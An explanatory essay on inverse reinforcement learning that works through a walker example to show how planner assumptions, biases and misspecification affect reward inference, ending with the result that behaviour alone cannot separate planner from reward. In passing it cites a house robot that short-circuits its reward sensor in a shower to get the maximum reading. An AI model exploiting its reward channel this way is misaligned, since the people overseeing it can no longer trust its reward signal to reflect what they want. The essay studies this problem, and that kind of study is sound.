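# Learning the planner in inverse reinforcement learning

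## What is a planner?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for inferring what someone wants from what they do. An algorithm receives a record of behaviour, such as the routes a driver takes through a city, and searches for a reward function that would explain it. A reward function scores each situation, or each action in a situation, by how much the person wants it. Inverse reinforcement learning reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the programmer supplies the reward function and the machine learns behaviour that scores well.

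To infer what a person wants from their behaviour, an algorithm needs an account of how wants lead to behaviour. This account is the planner, a function that takes a reward function, computes how good each action is, and outputs behaviour, including the person's mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline anyway. The student wanted to meet the deadline but underestimated how long writing takes. Most methods in the field nevertheless assume a planner without systematic errors of this kind. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) credits Shah and colleagues with pioneering the alternative, which is to learn the planner from data.

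### States, actions and values

The standard description of the person's situation is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. This is less restrictive than it seems because the state can always include the whole history, as *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) points out.

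For the inverse problem, it helps to split this object into two parts: the reward function, which the observer doesn't know, and the world model, which the observer usually does know. The world model consists of the states, the actions and the transition probabilities. Papers draw the line in slightly different places. For instance, Shah and colleagues include the planning horizon (how many steps ahead the person plans) in the world model, while Armstrong and Mindermann leave it out. When the aim is to describe how a person plans, horizon and discount fit more naturally with the planner, because two people with the same world model can plan different distances ahead.

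A walker stands at a fork in the road. One branch leads to a café, which is one step away and worth 4 to the walker. The other leads home, which is three steps away and worth 10. After choosing a branch, the walker has no more choices to make, and the walk ends at the café or at home. The discount factor is 0.9. The world model is the map, which consists of the fork, two street corners on the way home, and the two destinations. The reward function assigns 4 to the café, 10 to home, and zero to everywhere else.

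A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. On this map, it is a single number, the probability of turning towards the café. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted reward the person can expect from that state onwards while following the policy. The value of an action, written $Q(s,a)$, is the discounted reward the person can expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. "Value" here means expected reward and has no moral sense.

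The best achievable action values satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, averaged over the states the action might lead to. Although $Q^*$ appears on both sides, the equation has exactly one solution. We can approach it by starting with all values at zero, computing the right-hand side, substituting the results back in, and repeating. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$.

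On the fork, four rounds are enough. The walker collects a place's reward on reaching it, and each step needed to get there multiplies that reward by 0.9. In the first round each place's value is its own reward, so the café has 4, home has 10 and the fork has 0. In the second round the café gives the fork a value of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and the street corner nearest home gets 0.9 × 10 = 9. In the third round the next corner gets 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, but at the fork the road home is still worth 0. In the fourth round the road home is worth 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29 at the fork, and the values don't change after that. Since 7.29 is more than 3.6, a walker who plans exactly goes home.

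### The inverse problem and its usual planners

*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) was the first paper to state the reverse question formally: given the world model and a policy that is optimal for some reward function, find the reward function. Ng and Russell had two uses in mind: letting a machine learn a skill from an expert's example, and finding out what a natural system is optimising. They also saw that a large set of reward functions will usually fit the same behaviour. On the fork, for example, with the café at 4, any value of home above about 4.94 produces the same walk. They suggested heuristics for choosing among such reward functions.

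Their planner was the optimal one, which gives positive probability only to actions with the highest value. Real people don't behave like that. Two people at the same fork will often turn different ways, and so will one person on different days. If the optimal planner gives probability one to going home, a single recorded visit to the café has probability zero, and the model can't explain it.

The usual repair is the Boltzmann planner, which Ramachandran and Amir brought into inverse reinforcement learning in 2007. It computes the same action values but chooses with probability proportional to their exponential:

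$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(Q^*(s,a)/\sigma\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(Q^*(s,a')/\sigma\right)}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the noise level. (Many papers write $\beta$ for $1/\sigma$, so a high $\beta$ means little noise.) As the noise goes to zero, the Boltzmann planner becomes the optimal one, and as it grows, the choice approaches 50/50. With a noise level of 1, the probability of choosing the café at the fork is $e^{3.6}/(e^{3.6}+e^{7.29})$, or about 2.4%. With a noise level of 4, it is about 28%. The probability depends only on the gap between the two values, 3.69, divided by the noise level, so at a given noise level, the more value a mistake loses, the rarer it is.

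The maximum causal entropy planner is a close relative, and Skalse and Abate count it with the other two as the field's standard assumptions. It maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping the policy random. The bonus changes the Bellman equation by replacing the maximum over next actions with a "soft" maximum, $\sigma \log \sum_{a'} \exp(Q(s',a')/\sigma)$, which is higher when a state offers several good options. Having two equally good options instead of one adds about 0.69 times the noise level $\sigma$ to the state's value. On the fork, the soft maximum equals the ordinary one after the first turn because each corner has only one available action, so the probability of the café is again 2.4%.

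The meaning of that 2.4% is less settled than the formula. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares this literature with a branch of econometrics that derived the same equations in a different way. In the economists' version, the person makes no mistakes. Each action carries an extra payoff that the person knows about and the researcher can't see. If these hidden payoffs follow a Gumbel distribution, the choices look to the researcher exactly like those of the maximum causal entropy planner. Ramachandran and Amir's model treats the same randomness as error. So the walker's occasional trip to the café could be a mistake, or the walker could have been hungry that day.

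### The planner as a function

Shah and colleagues write the planner as a function $D$ that takes a world model $w$ and a reward function $r$ and returns a policy:

$$D : (w, r) \mapsto \pi$$

Armstrong and Mindermann, and Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) in *Human irrationality*, use a shorter form, in which the planner takes a reward function and returns a policy. Skalse and Abate call nearly the same thing a "behavioural model". The shorter form keeps the world model fixed, which causes no problems as long as the person stays in one environment. If the world model is an explicit input, one can take the planner from the fork example, give it the map of another town and predict what the same person would do there.

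If the planner is a function, it must return a single policy for each pair of inputs. The Boltzmann planner does this automatically. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) notes that the optimal planner doesn't quite, because several policies can be optimal for one reward function. If the café were worth 8.1, both branches would come to 7.29, and going home, going to the café and tossing a coin to choose between them would all be equally good. An optimal planner therefore needs a tie-breaking rule to count as a function, whereas a Boltzmann planner splits its choices evenly in a tie.

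For the planners described so far, the function breaks into two steps:

1. From the world model and the reward function to action values. This is the evaluation, and the Bellman equation does it.
2. From action values to action probabilities. This is the choice rule.

The optimal and Boltzmann planners evaluate actions in the same way and differ only in how they choose among them. The maximum causal entropy planner changes both steps. A planner could also keep the same choice rule but evaluate actions inaccurately, which is how most of what people ordinarily call bias would be modelled. Dividing a planner into these two steps is convenient, but Armstrong and Mindermann's definition does not require a planner to compute values. A function that ignored the reward and always returned the same policy would still qualify.

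### Where bias can enter

Chan and colleagues give concrete examples of possible planners by altering the parts of the Bellman update one at a time. They call a planner irrational if, for at least one reward function, it returns a policy with a lower expected value than the best policy. Because one such reward function is enough, an irrational planner can have a serious defect that doesn't affect what the person does today.

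The horizon is a good example. Suppose the walker looks only two steps ahead. In the calculation above, the updates then stop after the third round, when the café's reward has reached the fork but home's has not. The walker compares 3.6 with 0 and goes to the café, although home is worth more than twice as much to them. If home had been worth only 4, an exact planner would have compared 3.6 with about 2.9 and also gone to the café, so the short horizon would not have changed the choice.

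There is some evidence that people plan in this way, at least part of the time. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, note that standard methods assume planning over the full horizon. They built a planner that mixes several depths of foresight, with weights that depend on the current state, and uses a learned estimate for everything past the cut-off. They fitted it to 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. On held-out episodes, it picked the person's action 64.7% of the time in the first task and 71.8% in the second, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for the standard version. A mixture of policies is also more flexible than a single policy, so this comparison alone doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the limited foresight.

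A steep discount can produce the same walk as a short horizon. On the fork, any discount below about 0.63 makes the café the better choice. At 0.5, for example, the café is worth 2 and home is worth 1.25. But a steep discount and a short horizon respond differently to the size of the rewards. If the value of home rises to 1,000, the walker with a discount of 0.5 goes home, because the discounted reward is now 125. The walker with the two-step horizon still goes to the café, because home is beyond that horizon. Discounting also need not shrink rewards by a constant factor per step. In hyperbolic discounting, a common description of human impatience, the factor changes with the delay.

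Bias can also come from the person's beliefs. The $T$ in the Bellman equation should be the probabilities the person believes, but *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) observes that methods of this kind normally use the true ones. A walker who wrongly believes there is more than about a 51% chance that the road home is closed will head for the café, even though the walker plans correctly given that belief. Chan and colleagues also distort the reward as it enters the calculation, for instance by weighting losses more heavily than gains. This distortion could as easily be assigned to the reward function, by saying that the person really does mind losses more.

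That leaves the choice rule, which is the only source of error in the Boltzmann planner. Its errors are random, unlike the others. Over a hundred evenings, a Boltzmann walker with noise level 1 ends up at the café two or three times, and would go there less often if home were worth more. The walker with the two-step horizon ends up there on all hundred. If that walker also has noise level 1, they get home on two or three of the evenings, by chance.

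## Why is learning a policy not enough?

An observer who watches the two-step walker for a hundred evenings could ignore rewards and planners and just learn the policy. The simplest way is behavioural cloning, which treats each recorded state and action as a training example and fits a function that predicts the action from the state. After a hundred evenings at the café, the clone correctly predicts another. For some purposes, the observer needs nothing more. Skalse and Abate (2022) note in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even an inferred reward function can help a machine imitate a skill without matching the person's intentions.

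A policy isn't enough to find out what someone wants, because a clone copies the person's mistakes along with everything else. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and trained a clone on the recordings. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. The clone learned to fly the same way, and nothing in it marks the crashes as mistakes. The walker's clone also gives the café a probability of one whether the walker likes the café better than home or just doesn't look far enough ahead.

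The clone can also fail when the map changes. Suppose the town opens a shortcut that puts home one step from the fork. Home is now within the walker's horizon, so the walker compares 9 with 3.6 and goes home. The clone still predicts the café, because its input is the fork, not the map. An observer could add the map as an input and train on many towns, but then the clone's accuracy depends on how closely the new town resembles the old ones. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on misspecified models in inverse reinforcement learning, give the example of using the policies of 1930s drivers to improve a self-driving car.

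### Prediction under changed conditions

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much an observer can conclude about an AI system's choices in a new environment from its choices in an old one. They assume, in the observer's favour, that the system always takes the action it expects to be best, that the observer can see the payoffs, and that the system has correct beliefs about what its actions lead to in the original environment. But the observer doesn't know the system's full world model, and many world models fit the same observations.

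The running example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments. In the original environment, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for all of these patients and treatment 0 for half of them. The system then moves to patients who take a second drug that holds everyone's blood pressure at that level. To rule out treatment 0, the observer has to show that it is worse than treatment 1 under every world model that fits the record. The record doesn't show how the other 60% would respond once the drug had changed their blood pressure. In the worst case for treatment 1, it works for none of them and has an overall success rate of 0.4. In the best case for treatment 0, it works for all of them and has an overall success rate of 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. The difference is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, so the observer can't rule out treatment 0. The same calculation for treatment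 1 gives −0.8, so the observer can't rule it out either.

Bellot and colleagues prove that this test is exact for changes that fix a variable at a known value. If no action passes it, some world models fit everything the observer saw, but opposite choices are best under them. The test is easier to pass when the new conditions were already common in the old environment. With the same success rates, the observer could have ruled out treatment 0 if more than two-thirds of the original patients had had that blood pressure. Records from several environments also narrow the range. But if the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, no record of behaviour rules out any action.

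People are harder to predict than this agent because an observer cannot see their rewards and they do not always make the best choices. Bellot and colleagues note that when the agent pursues a hidden payoff with no known relation to the visible one, the observer can again rule out nothing. Inferring the reward is also not enough for prediction. In the medical example, the observer knows both the payoff and the choice rule but still cannot predict the agent's choices without knowing its beliefs about the new patients. To predict a person on a new map, an observer needs to know the person's reward function, how they plan and what they believe about the map.

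### Even a complete policy leaves out the mistakes

More data would fill the gaps in the record. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considered the extreme case in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He examined a proposal for controlling AI in which a system observes what its user says and does, infers what the user wants, and helps bring it about. He assumed the system had unlimited computing power and the user's complete policy, a table of what the user would do after any sequence of observations.

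The system can use such a table to look up what the walker would do after the shortcut opens, but the table alone isn't enough for it to do better than the walker. To do better, the system has to decide which of the walker's choices are mistakes, and the table doesn't record that. A more accurate model of the walker doesn't help, because a perfectly accurate model reproduces every mistake.

A machine that imitates a competent person may be useful enough, and Christiano's argument doesn't count against that use. The argument applies when someone wants a system to find a better policy than the one it learned from. For example, a route planner that learned from the short-sighted walker might need to find a route that gets the walker home.

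### The fork run backwards

To do better than the walker, the observer has to infer the reward function, and the first step is to ask how probable the observed policy $\pi$ would be if the reward function were $r$. A reward function doesn't produce behaviour without a planner, so the calculation has to run through every planner $D$ that the walker might have:

$$P(\pi \mid r) = \sum_{D} P(\pi \mid r, D)\, P(D)$$

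The first factor is the probability that planner $D$ turns $r$ into $\pi$. The second is the probability that the walker has planner $D$, assumed to be independent of the reward. Most methods give one planner a probability of one, so the sum has a single term and the assumption about the planner is easy to overlook.

Suppose that the café is worth 4, that home is worth either 4 or 10, and that the observer initially thinks both values are equally likely. The walker plans either exactly or two steps ahead. If home is worth 4, both planners lead to the café. If home is worth 10, only the two-step planner does. An observer who gives the two-step planner a prior probability of 0.3 expects the café trips with probability 1 if home is worth 4 and 0.3 if it is worth 10. After seeing the trips, this observer concludes that home is worth 10 with probability 0.3/1.3, or about 23%. An observer who is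 sure of exact planning gives that value a probability of zero, while one who is sure of the two-step planner keeps it at 50%, because that walker would go to the café in either case. Seeing another thousand evenings at the café wouldn't change these probabilities. They differ only because the observers assign different prior probabilities to the planners, $P(D)$, which, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved, an observer can't learn from behaviour alone.

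The observer who assumes exact planning reaches a false conclusion. An exact planner would choose the café only if 0.9 times its worth is at least 0.729 times the worth of home. The observer therefore concludes that home is worth at most 1.23 times as much as the café, when it is worth 2.5 times as much. A machine that acted on this conclusion would take the walker to the café every evening, and each trip would give the walker 3.69 less value than going home, measured at the fork.

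Adding noise to the assumed planner doesn't fix this. With a noise level of 1, the two-step walker still goes to the café on about 97% of evenings. An observer assumes a Boltzmann planner with the same noise level, knows that the café is worth 4, and looks for a value of home that would produce that percentage. At that noise level, 97% corresponds to a gap of 3.6 between the values of the two branches. The café branch alone is worth 3.6, so the observer concludes that home is worth nothing. If the observer also fits the noise level, the estimate of home's value can rise, but never above 4.94, because a Boltzmann planner always chooses the better branch more often. With home valued at zero, the observer would repeat the clone's error and predict the café even after the shortcut opens.

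Suppose a graduate student starts a paper four weeks before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but it takes six and the student misses the deadline. The student's estimate is an example of the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own tasks will take. An observer who assumes the student's beliefs were accurate thinks the student knew four weeks was too short, and concludes that the deadline didn't matter much to them. An observer whose planner includes the planning fallacy sees that the student left twice as much time as they thought they needed, and concludes that the deadline mattered a good deal. Only the second observer would suggest starting earlier next time.

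### What a wrong planner does to the estimate

Steinhardt and Evans describe several ways to end up with a wrong planner. An observer may overestimate what a person is able to do, and then mistake inability for dislike. They may also overestimate what the person knows. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes they knew this will infer that they wanted a walk. In both cases the resulting model fits the recorded actions well, so checking its predictions against them doesn't reveal the problem.

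Steinhardt and Evans also ran a numerical example. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task. Working lowers her utility by 1, finishing earns her an unknown reward, and each day of delay lowers her utility slightly more. A rational agent would do the task on the first day or never, but Alice waits until the last day. Steinhardt and Evans gave this record, one day at a time, to two inference methods. One assumed that Alice was optimal apart from random noise of unknown strength. After six days of waiting, it assigned a very high probability to her caring less about finishing the task than about avoiding the work. When she finally did it, the estimate went back to roughly where it had started, because the method now attributed the whole sequence to noise. The other method also allowed for the possibility that Alice procrastinates because of hyperbolic discounting. It didn't need to be told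 in advance that she does, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

Choosing whichever explanation predicts best can still select the wrong one. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring job for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. The theory that this person enjoys boring jobs predicts 99% of the days correctly. The true theory predicts every day correctly only if it is right about how the job leads to the goal, and a small error there could bring it below 99%. They think it is reasonable to object that real behaviour has more detail, so that someone working towards a goal would do the job in a recognisably different way. But they point out that in language modelling, simple models that predicted each word from the previous few had outperformed models built on grammatical structure. This is only an analogy, and the result for human behaviour would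 depend on how much detail the data contain.

### How accurate does the planner have to be?

No model of a person will be perfect, so it matters whether a small error in the planner causes only a small error in the reward function. Hong and colleagues studied this for the usual method, which picks the reward parameters that make the recorded actions most probable. They measured the planner's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real policy and the assumed one. The divergence is zero when the two policies give the same probabilities, and it grows as the assumed policy gets worse at predicting the person's actions.

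Hong and colleagues' first theorem covers any environment with continuous actions (how hard to press a pedal, for example), any assumed planner and any record of behaviour. It shows that the real planner can differ from the assumed one by as little as one likes, in every state and for every reward, and still lead to a huge error in the inferred reward. The squared error is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards. The proof supposes that the person has a bias that makes them overrate a few tiny ranges of actions, which contain every action on record. These ranges are so narrow that the bias barely changes the divergence between the two planners, but the observer's estimate depends entirely on the actions inside them. In one example, a person who wants numbers near 0 overrates a tiny range around 1 and picks 1, so the observer concludes that they want high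 numbers. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since the bias has to fit the record exactly.

Their second theorem rules out such cases by assuming that both policies are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. This is usually plausible, but they found a simple grid of nine cells where it fails. Under the assumption, the expected squared error obeys

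$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\!\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big) \right]$$

where $\theta^*$ stands for the true reward parameters, $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones, $\pi^*$ for the real policy and $\tilde\pi$ for the assumed one. The right-hand side averages the divergence over the states the person visits, and $c$ measures how strongly log-concave the policies are. Halving the divergence halves the bound.

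Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence itself when the person has a wrong discount or wrong beliefs about the environment. These bounds can be very loose. If the walker with noise level 1 has a discount of 0.89 and the observer assumes 0.9, the upper bound is about 36, while the actual divergence at the fork is about 0.0005.

In their experiments, the reward error shrank along with the planner's error. They simulated short-sighted and overconfident agents on three small grids, and agents with false beliefs or incomplete training in Lunar Lander. For the human data, they treated the clone of the ten players as the true policy and moved the assumed policy towards it in steps, starting from near-optimal play. The estimate of the landing pad's location improved as the assumed policy got closer to the clone. This is encouraging, but the test was favourable because the unknown reward was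 a single number and they improved the assumed policy by mixing in the true one, which a real observer doesn't have.

### Which errors the standard planners tolerate

Skalse and Abate ask which real planners an observer can mistake for a standard one and still get the reward function right. Their weaker standard for getting it right requires the inferred reward function to have the same optimal policies as the true one, and their stricter standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

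| Assumed planner | Errors it tolerates if only the optimal policies matter | Errors it tolerates if the full ranking matters |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None, and it can fail even when the assumption is true |
| Boltzmann | Any, as long as the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Only a wrong noise level |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

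The Boltzmann row explains much of what happens at the fork. A walker who plans exactly but occasionally wanders to the café satisfies the condition in the middle column, even if the exponential formula gets the frequency of those trips wrong. The noisy two-step walker fails it because they most often make the worse choice. So the Boltzmann planner can tolerate many kinds of random error, but not a systematic error that changes which action the person takes most often.

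None of the three planners tolerates a wrong discount or wrong transition probabilities under either standard. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, a later paper by Skalse and Abate, shows that even nearly correct values for these do not guarantee nearly correct results, although the two had expected they would. The paper measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite order. Two unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. The paper proves that no guarantee of a distance below 0.5 is possible, however small the error in the discount.

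The fork shows how this can happen. Suppose the true discount is 0.9 and the observer assumes 0.89. The observer could take any reward function that fits the data and add a bonus of 890 for turning towards home and a penalty of 1,000 on the following step. At a discount of 0.89 the two cancel, so the new reward function fits just as well. At 0.9 they leave a loss of 10, which would make the café look better to a walker who had valued home 3.69 more. With larger bonuses and penalties, an even smaller error in the discount could have the same effect.

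But few people have rewards like that. Allowing rewards only for being at the café or at home rules out the bonus and the penalty. The same error in the discount then moves the limit on home's value from 1.23 to 1.26 times the café's. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the reward functions like this may avoid some of their negative results, provided the restricted set still includes the true one.

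This also accounts for much of the apparent conflict with Hong and colleagues, who assume that exactly one setting of the reward parameters fits the data best. *Quantifying the Sensitivity* argues that real problems usually violate this assumption. It also criticizes squared distance, because two reward functions with tiny values can be very close together and still rank all policies in opposite orders. The squared-distance criticism is fair in general but matters less in Lunar Lander, where the parameter is the landing pad's position and a small error puts the pad slightly to one side.

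## Can behaviour alone separate planner from reward?

The observer at the fork needed to know how likely each planner was, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the observer can't learn this from behaviour alone. Like Christiano, they assume that the observer already knows the person's complete policy $\pi$, and they also assume perfect knowledge of the environment. The task is to find a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ such that $p(R) = \pi$. They call any such pair compatible with the policy.

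### Every reward function fits

The theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, some planner $p$ satisfies $p(R) = \pi$. To prove this, take the planner that returns $\pi$ for every reward function. Conversely, any planner that can produce $\pi$ does so for some reward function. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward function, and rules out only planners that never produce the observed policy.

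The proof needs only one absurd planner, but many others would work. Suppose the walker passes the fork on Friday and Saturday and turns towards the café or home each time, which gives four possible policies. The observer considers three reward functions: the walker prefers home, prefers the café, or likes them equally. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each reward function, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 planners. The walker goes to the café on both days. If the walker prefers home, the planner must assign "café twice" to that reward function but can assign any policy to the other two, which leaves 4 × 4 = 16 planners. Each of the other two reward functions also leaves 16.

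An observer who thinks all 64 planners are equally likely therefore gives the observed policy a probability of 16/64, or one quarter, under every reward function. If that observer was 70% sure that the walker prefers home, they are still 70% sure after watching two trips to the café.

A different prior over planners could change this, but the trips can't justify one prior over another, just as they couldn't for the earlier observers at the fork. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this need for an outside assumption with David Hume's argument that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be.

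### The degenerate pairs and the sign flip

Armstrong and Mindermann use the policy alone to construct three planner-reward pairs compatible with it. These pairs are degenerate, meaning that they explain the behaviour but we can't learn anything sensible about the person from them.

- The indifferent pair, $(p_\pi, 0)$, combines the planner that always returns $\pi$ with a reward of zero everywhere. On this account the walker wants nothing and goes to the café anyway.
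- The greedy pair, $(p_g, R_\pi)$, has a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person does in each state and 0 for anything else. The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, $p_g(R)(s) = \arg\max_a R(s,a)$, which is always the action that the person takes. On this account the walker wants exactly to turn towards the café at this fork, and never makes a mistake.
- The anti-greedy pair, $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$, gives −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and its planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. On this account the walker hates every step and always takes the worst one available.

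The minus sign in front of a planner means that the planner reverses the sign of every reward before it starts planning: $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. With this definition, any compatible pair has a mirror image that is also compatible:

$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi$$

The two-step walker values the café at 4 and home at 10. A mirror walker values them at −4 and −10, but always heads for the lowest-valued place within two steps. Both walkers therefore make the same turn at every fork. But reversing the sign of a reward function reverses its ranking of policies, so a machine that perfectly optimised the mirror walker's reward would give the real walker the worst available result.

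### How much a wrong guess can cost

The sign flip also limits what a cautious machine can achieve. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* for a different problem, in which a machine receives its rewards through a sensor that may be wrong. In their example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits the sensor and produces the maximum reading. If the robot has no information about the fault, it can't tell whether the shower is good or the reading is false. An observer who doesn't know the planner has the same problem, because the planner distorts the optimal policy as the sensor distorts the reward.

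In terms of planners, suppose the machine follows some policy whose value is $V$ under the reward function $R$. Let $M$ be the value of the best policy under $R$ and $m$ the value of the worst. The regret, the value lost compared with the best policy, is $M - V$. If the true reward function is $-R$, every value changes sign, so the best policy is worth $-m$, the machine's is worth $-V$, and the regret is $V - m$. Adding the two gives

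$$(M - V) + (V - m) = M - m$$

At least one of the two regrets must therefore be half of $M - m$ or more. For the reward function with the largest $M - m$, this difference is the greatest regret any policy could have. So whatever the machine does, its regret is at least half the maximum under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

On the fork, $M$ is 7.29 and $m$ is 3.6. A machine that takes the walker home loses nothing if the rewards are 4 and 10, and loses 3.69 if they are −4 and −10. Taking the walker to the café reverses those losses. Choosing by coin toss loses about 1.85 on average in both cases, half the maximum loss, and no policy has a smaller worst-case average loss.

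This bound covers only the worst case and gives no indication of how likely that case is. Everitt and colleagues also point out that the result is unsurprising, since a sensor that may distort rewards in any way has no connection to the true rewards. They get positive results by assuming that the sensor is accurate in some known states and wrong in only a limited number of others. The equivalent for people would be to assume that they make no mistakes in certain known situations. In a review published by NIPS (2018), the machine learning conference that accepted Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, one reviewer thought that extending the bound to planners took little work and that the result about simplicity was the main contribution.

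### Watching the person in more environments

If the observer knows that the planner is optimal, watching it in more environments helps a great deal in identifying the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Amin and Singh (2016), who divide the remaining ambiguity into two kinds. The first is harmless, because adding a constant to all rewards or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change which behaviour is best. The second comes from seeing too few environments, and watching an optimal planner in every possible environment would remove it.

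An unknown planner leaves an ambiguity that even this wouldn't remove. Write the planner as $D(w, r)$, with the world model as an input, and let $\pi_w$ be what the person does in world $w$. The planner defined by

$$D_\pi(w, r) = \pi_w \quad \text{for every } r$$

ignores the reward function but still reads the map. When the shortcut opens and the two-step walker starts going home, this planner's output changes as well. The mirror image also fits every map, because $D(w, -r)$ with the reward $-r$ gives the same output as the original pair. The greedy pair needs a small repair, since the walker now turns the other way at the same fork. If the state includes the map, its reward function can favour the café on the old map and home on the new one.

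An observer who restricts the reward function can rule out a particular planner by watching behaviour in more environments. Suppose the café is one step away and home is two on one map, and the café is two steps away and home is three on another. The two-step walker goes home on the first map and to the café on the second. An exact planner with a constant discount, who cares only about reaching the two places, would make the same choice on both maps unless the two options were exactly tied, because the extra step shrinks both rewards by the same factor. The observer can therefore reject exact planning for rewards of this kind. The indifferent pair and the mirror image still fit the behaviour on both maps.

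Economists face a milder version of the problem. Rawat and Rust explain that even if the researcher assumes the person chooses rationally, a policy doesn't determine the person's discount factor, beliefs and rewards together without further restrictions.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When many hypotheses fit the same data, the standard solution is to prefer the simplest. For example, infinitely many curves pass through three points on a straight line, but almost everyone would choose the line. The degenerate pairs look contrived, so one might expect Occam's razor to remove them. Armstrong writes in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* that he initially thought this might help.

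The most general measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, $K_L(x)$, which is the length of the shortest program in the computer language $L$ that outputs a description of the object $x$. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity because a short loop can print them, while a million random digits have high complexity because the program has to contain them. A prior based on this measure typically halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit of complexity.

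Take the simplest pair that fits the person's behaviour. A few more lines turn the program for this pair into a program for the indifferent pair:

1. Apply the planner to the reward function, which gives the policy.
2. Wrap the policy in a function that ignores its input, which gives the indifferent planner.
3. Attach a reward of zero.

For the greedy pair, the extra lines compute the policy, define a reward of 1 for actions that match it, and attach the greedy planner. The anti-greedy pair also needs two minus signs. These additions are the same for every person, so their length doesn't grow with the complexity of the person's behaviour.

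Armstrong and Mindermann call a language $c$-reasonable if none of these conversions, nor the sign flip, ever makes a pair more complex by more than $c$. Two propositions follow. Proposition 7 is that in such a language each degenerate pair is within $c$ of the simplest compatible pair:

$$K_L(\text{degenerate pair}) \;\le\; \min_{p(R)=\pi} K_L(p,R) + c$$

A planner-reward pair and its mirror image differ in complexity by at most $c$ (Proposition 8). Either can be the more complex one, since flipping the signs twice restores the original pair.

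How much this matters depends on $c$. Suppose the simplest pair takes a million bits and $c$ is 50. The degenerate pairs then take at most 1,000,050 bits, only 0.005% more. But a prior that halves the probability for every extra bit could still give the simplest pair about $10^{15}$ times the weight of a degenerate one. The NIPS reviewer similarly complained that the submitted version gave no upper limit for the constant, which could be large, and that the number of pairs within that distance of the simplest grows exponentially with it.

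### Is the sensible pair more complex?

Neither proposition gives the complexity of the pair we are looking for, the one that agrees with human judgements about what people want and where they go wrong. If that pair were the simplest, an observer who strictly preferred the simplest pair would find it. Armstrong and Mindermann believe that its complexity is well above the minimum (their Conjecture 9), but they haven't proved this and describe their arguments for it as mostly qualitative. They note that a formal definition of such a pair would probably already solve the problem.

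One argument is that human biases are intricate. In anchoring experiments, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods. A sensible pair has to include the size of this effect and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that judgements about rationality depend on who makes them. In a 1984 study by Miller, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour differently. Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a well-known economic puzzle, and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. A sensible pair would then contain information about the judge as well as the person being judged. After thousands of years of thought about rationality, nobody has found a simple procedure for inferring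 wants from behaviour.

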